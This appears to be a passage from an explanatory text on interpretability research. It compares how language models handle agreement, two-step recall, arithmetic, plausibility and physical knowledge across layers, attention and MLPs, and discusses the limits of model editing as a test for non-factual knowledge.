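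| Agreement | Subject from the first layers, verb position later | Early MLPs detect number, attention moves it, late MLPs favour a verb form | No clear sign, since the verb needs only one value | To new contexts, but not to other subjects (a few examples) |
| Two-step recall | End of the first hop in early layers, final token in middle ones | Attention moves the middle answer, and MLPs contribute more than attention to the final one | Enrichment in the first hop, then a second lookup | Often not from a single fact to the two-step answer |
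| Arithmetic | Final token, middle to late layers | Attention brings the numbers together, and late MLPs compute the result | No, the model computes the result at the final token | Untested |
| Plausibility | Single words in early layers after fine-tuning, whole sentences in middle to late ones | Early MLPs matter, but the parts that combine the words are unknown | Similar stages for questions about named things, untested for simple events | Partly to similar statements, hardly at all to reasons |
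| Physical knowledge | Untested for properties such as weight; locations move from the description to the question and then the final token | Untested for properties; attention heads carry locations | Untested | Untested |

Arithmetic differs most clearly from factual recall, and the first half of two-step recall resembles factual recall most closely. Agreement falls in between because it also uses attention to transfer information but depends more on late MLPs.

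The row for physical knowledge has the largest gaps, and even its entries about location concern information that the model gets from the prompt. The fact that glass is fragile has to come from the model's weights, so the location entries are poor evidence of how a model stores facts like this.

Editing is the hardest test to apply to knowledge other than facts. If researchers changed a model's answer to "47 + 38 =", it would be unclear how its answer to "48 + 38 =" should change. For a comparable test of arithmetic, they could change how the model handles one kind of step, such as adding numbers that end in 7 and 8, and check whether every sum that uses this step changes to match.
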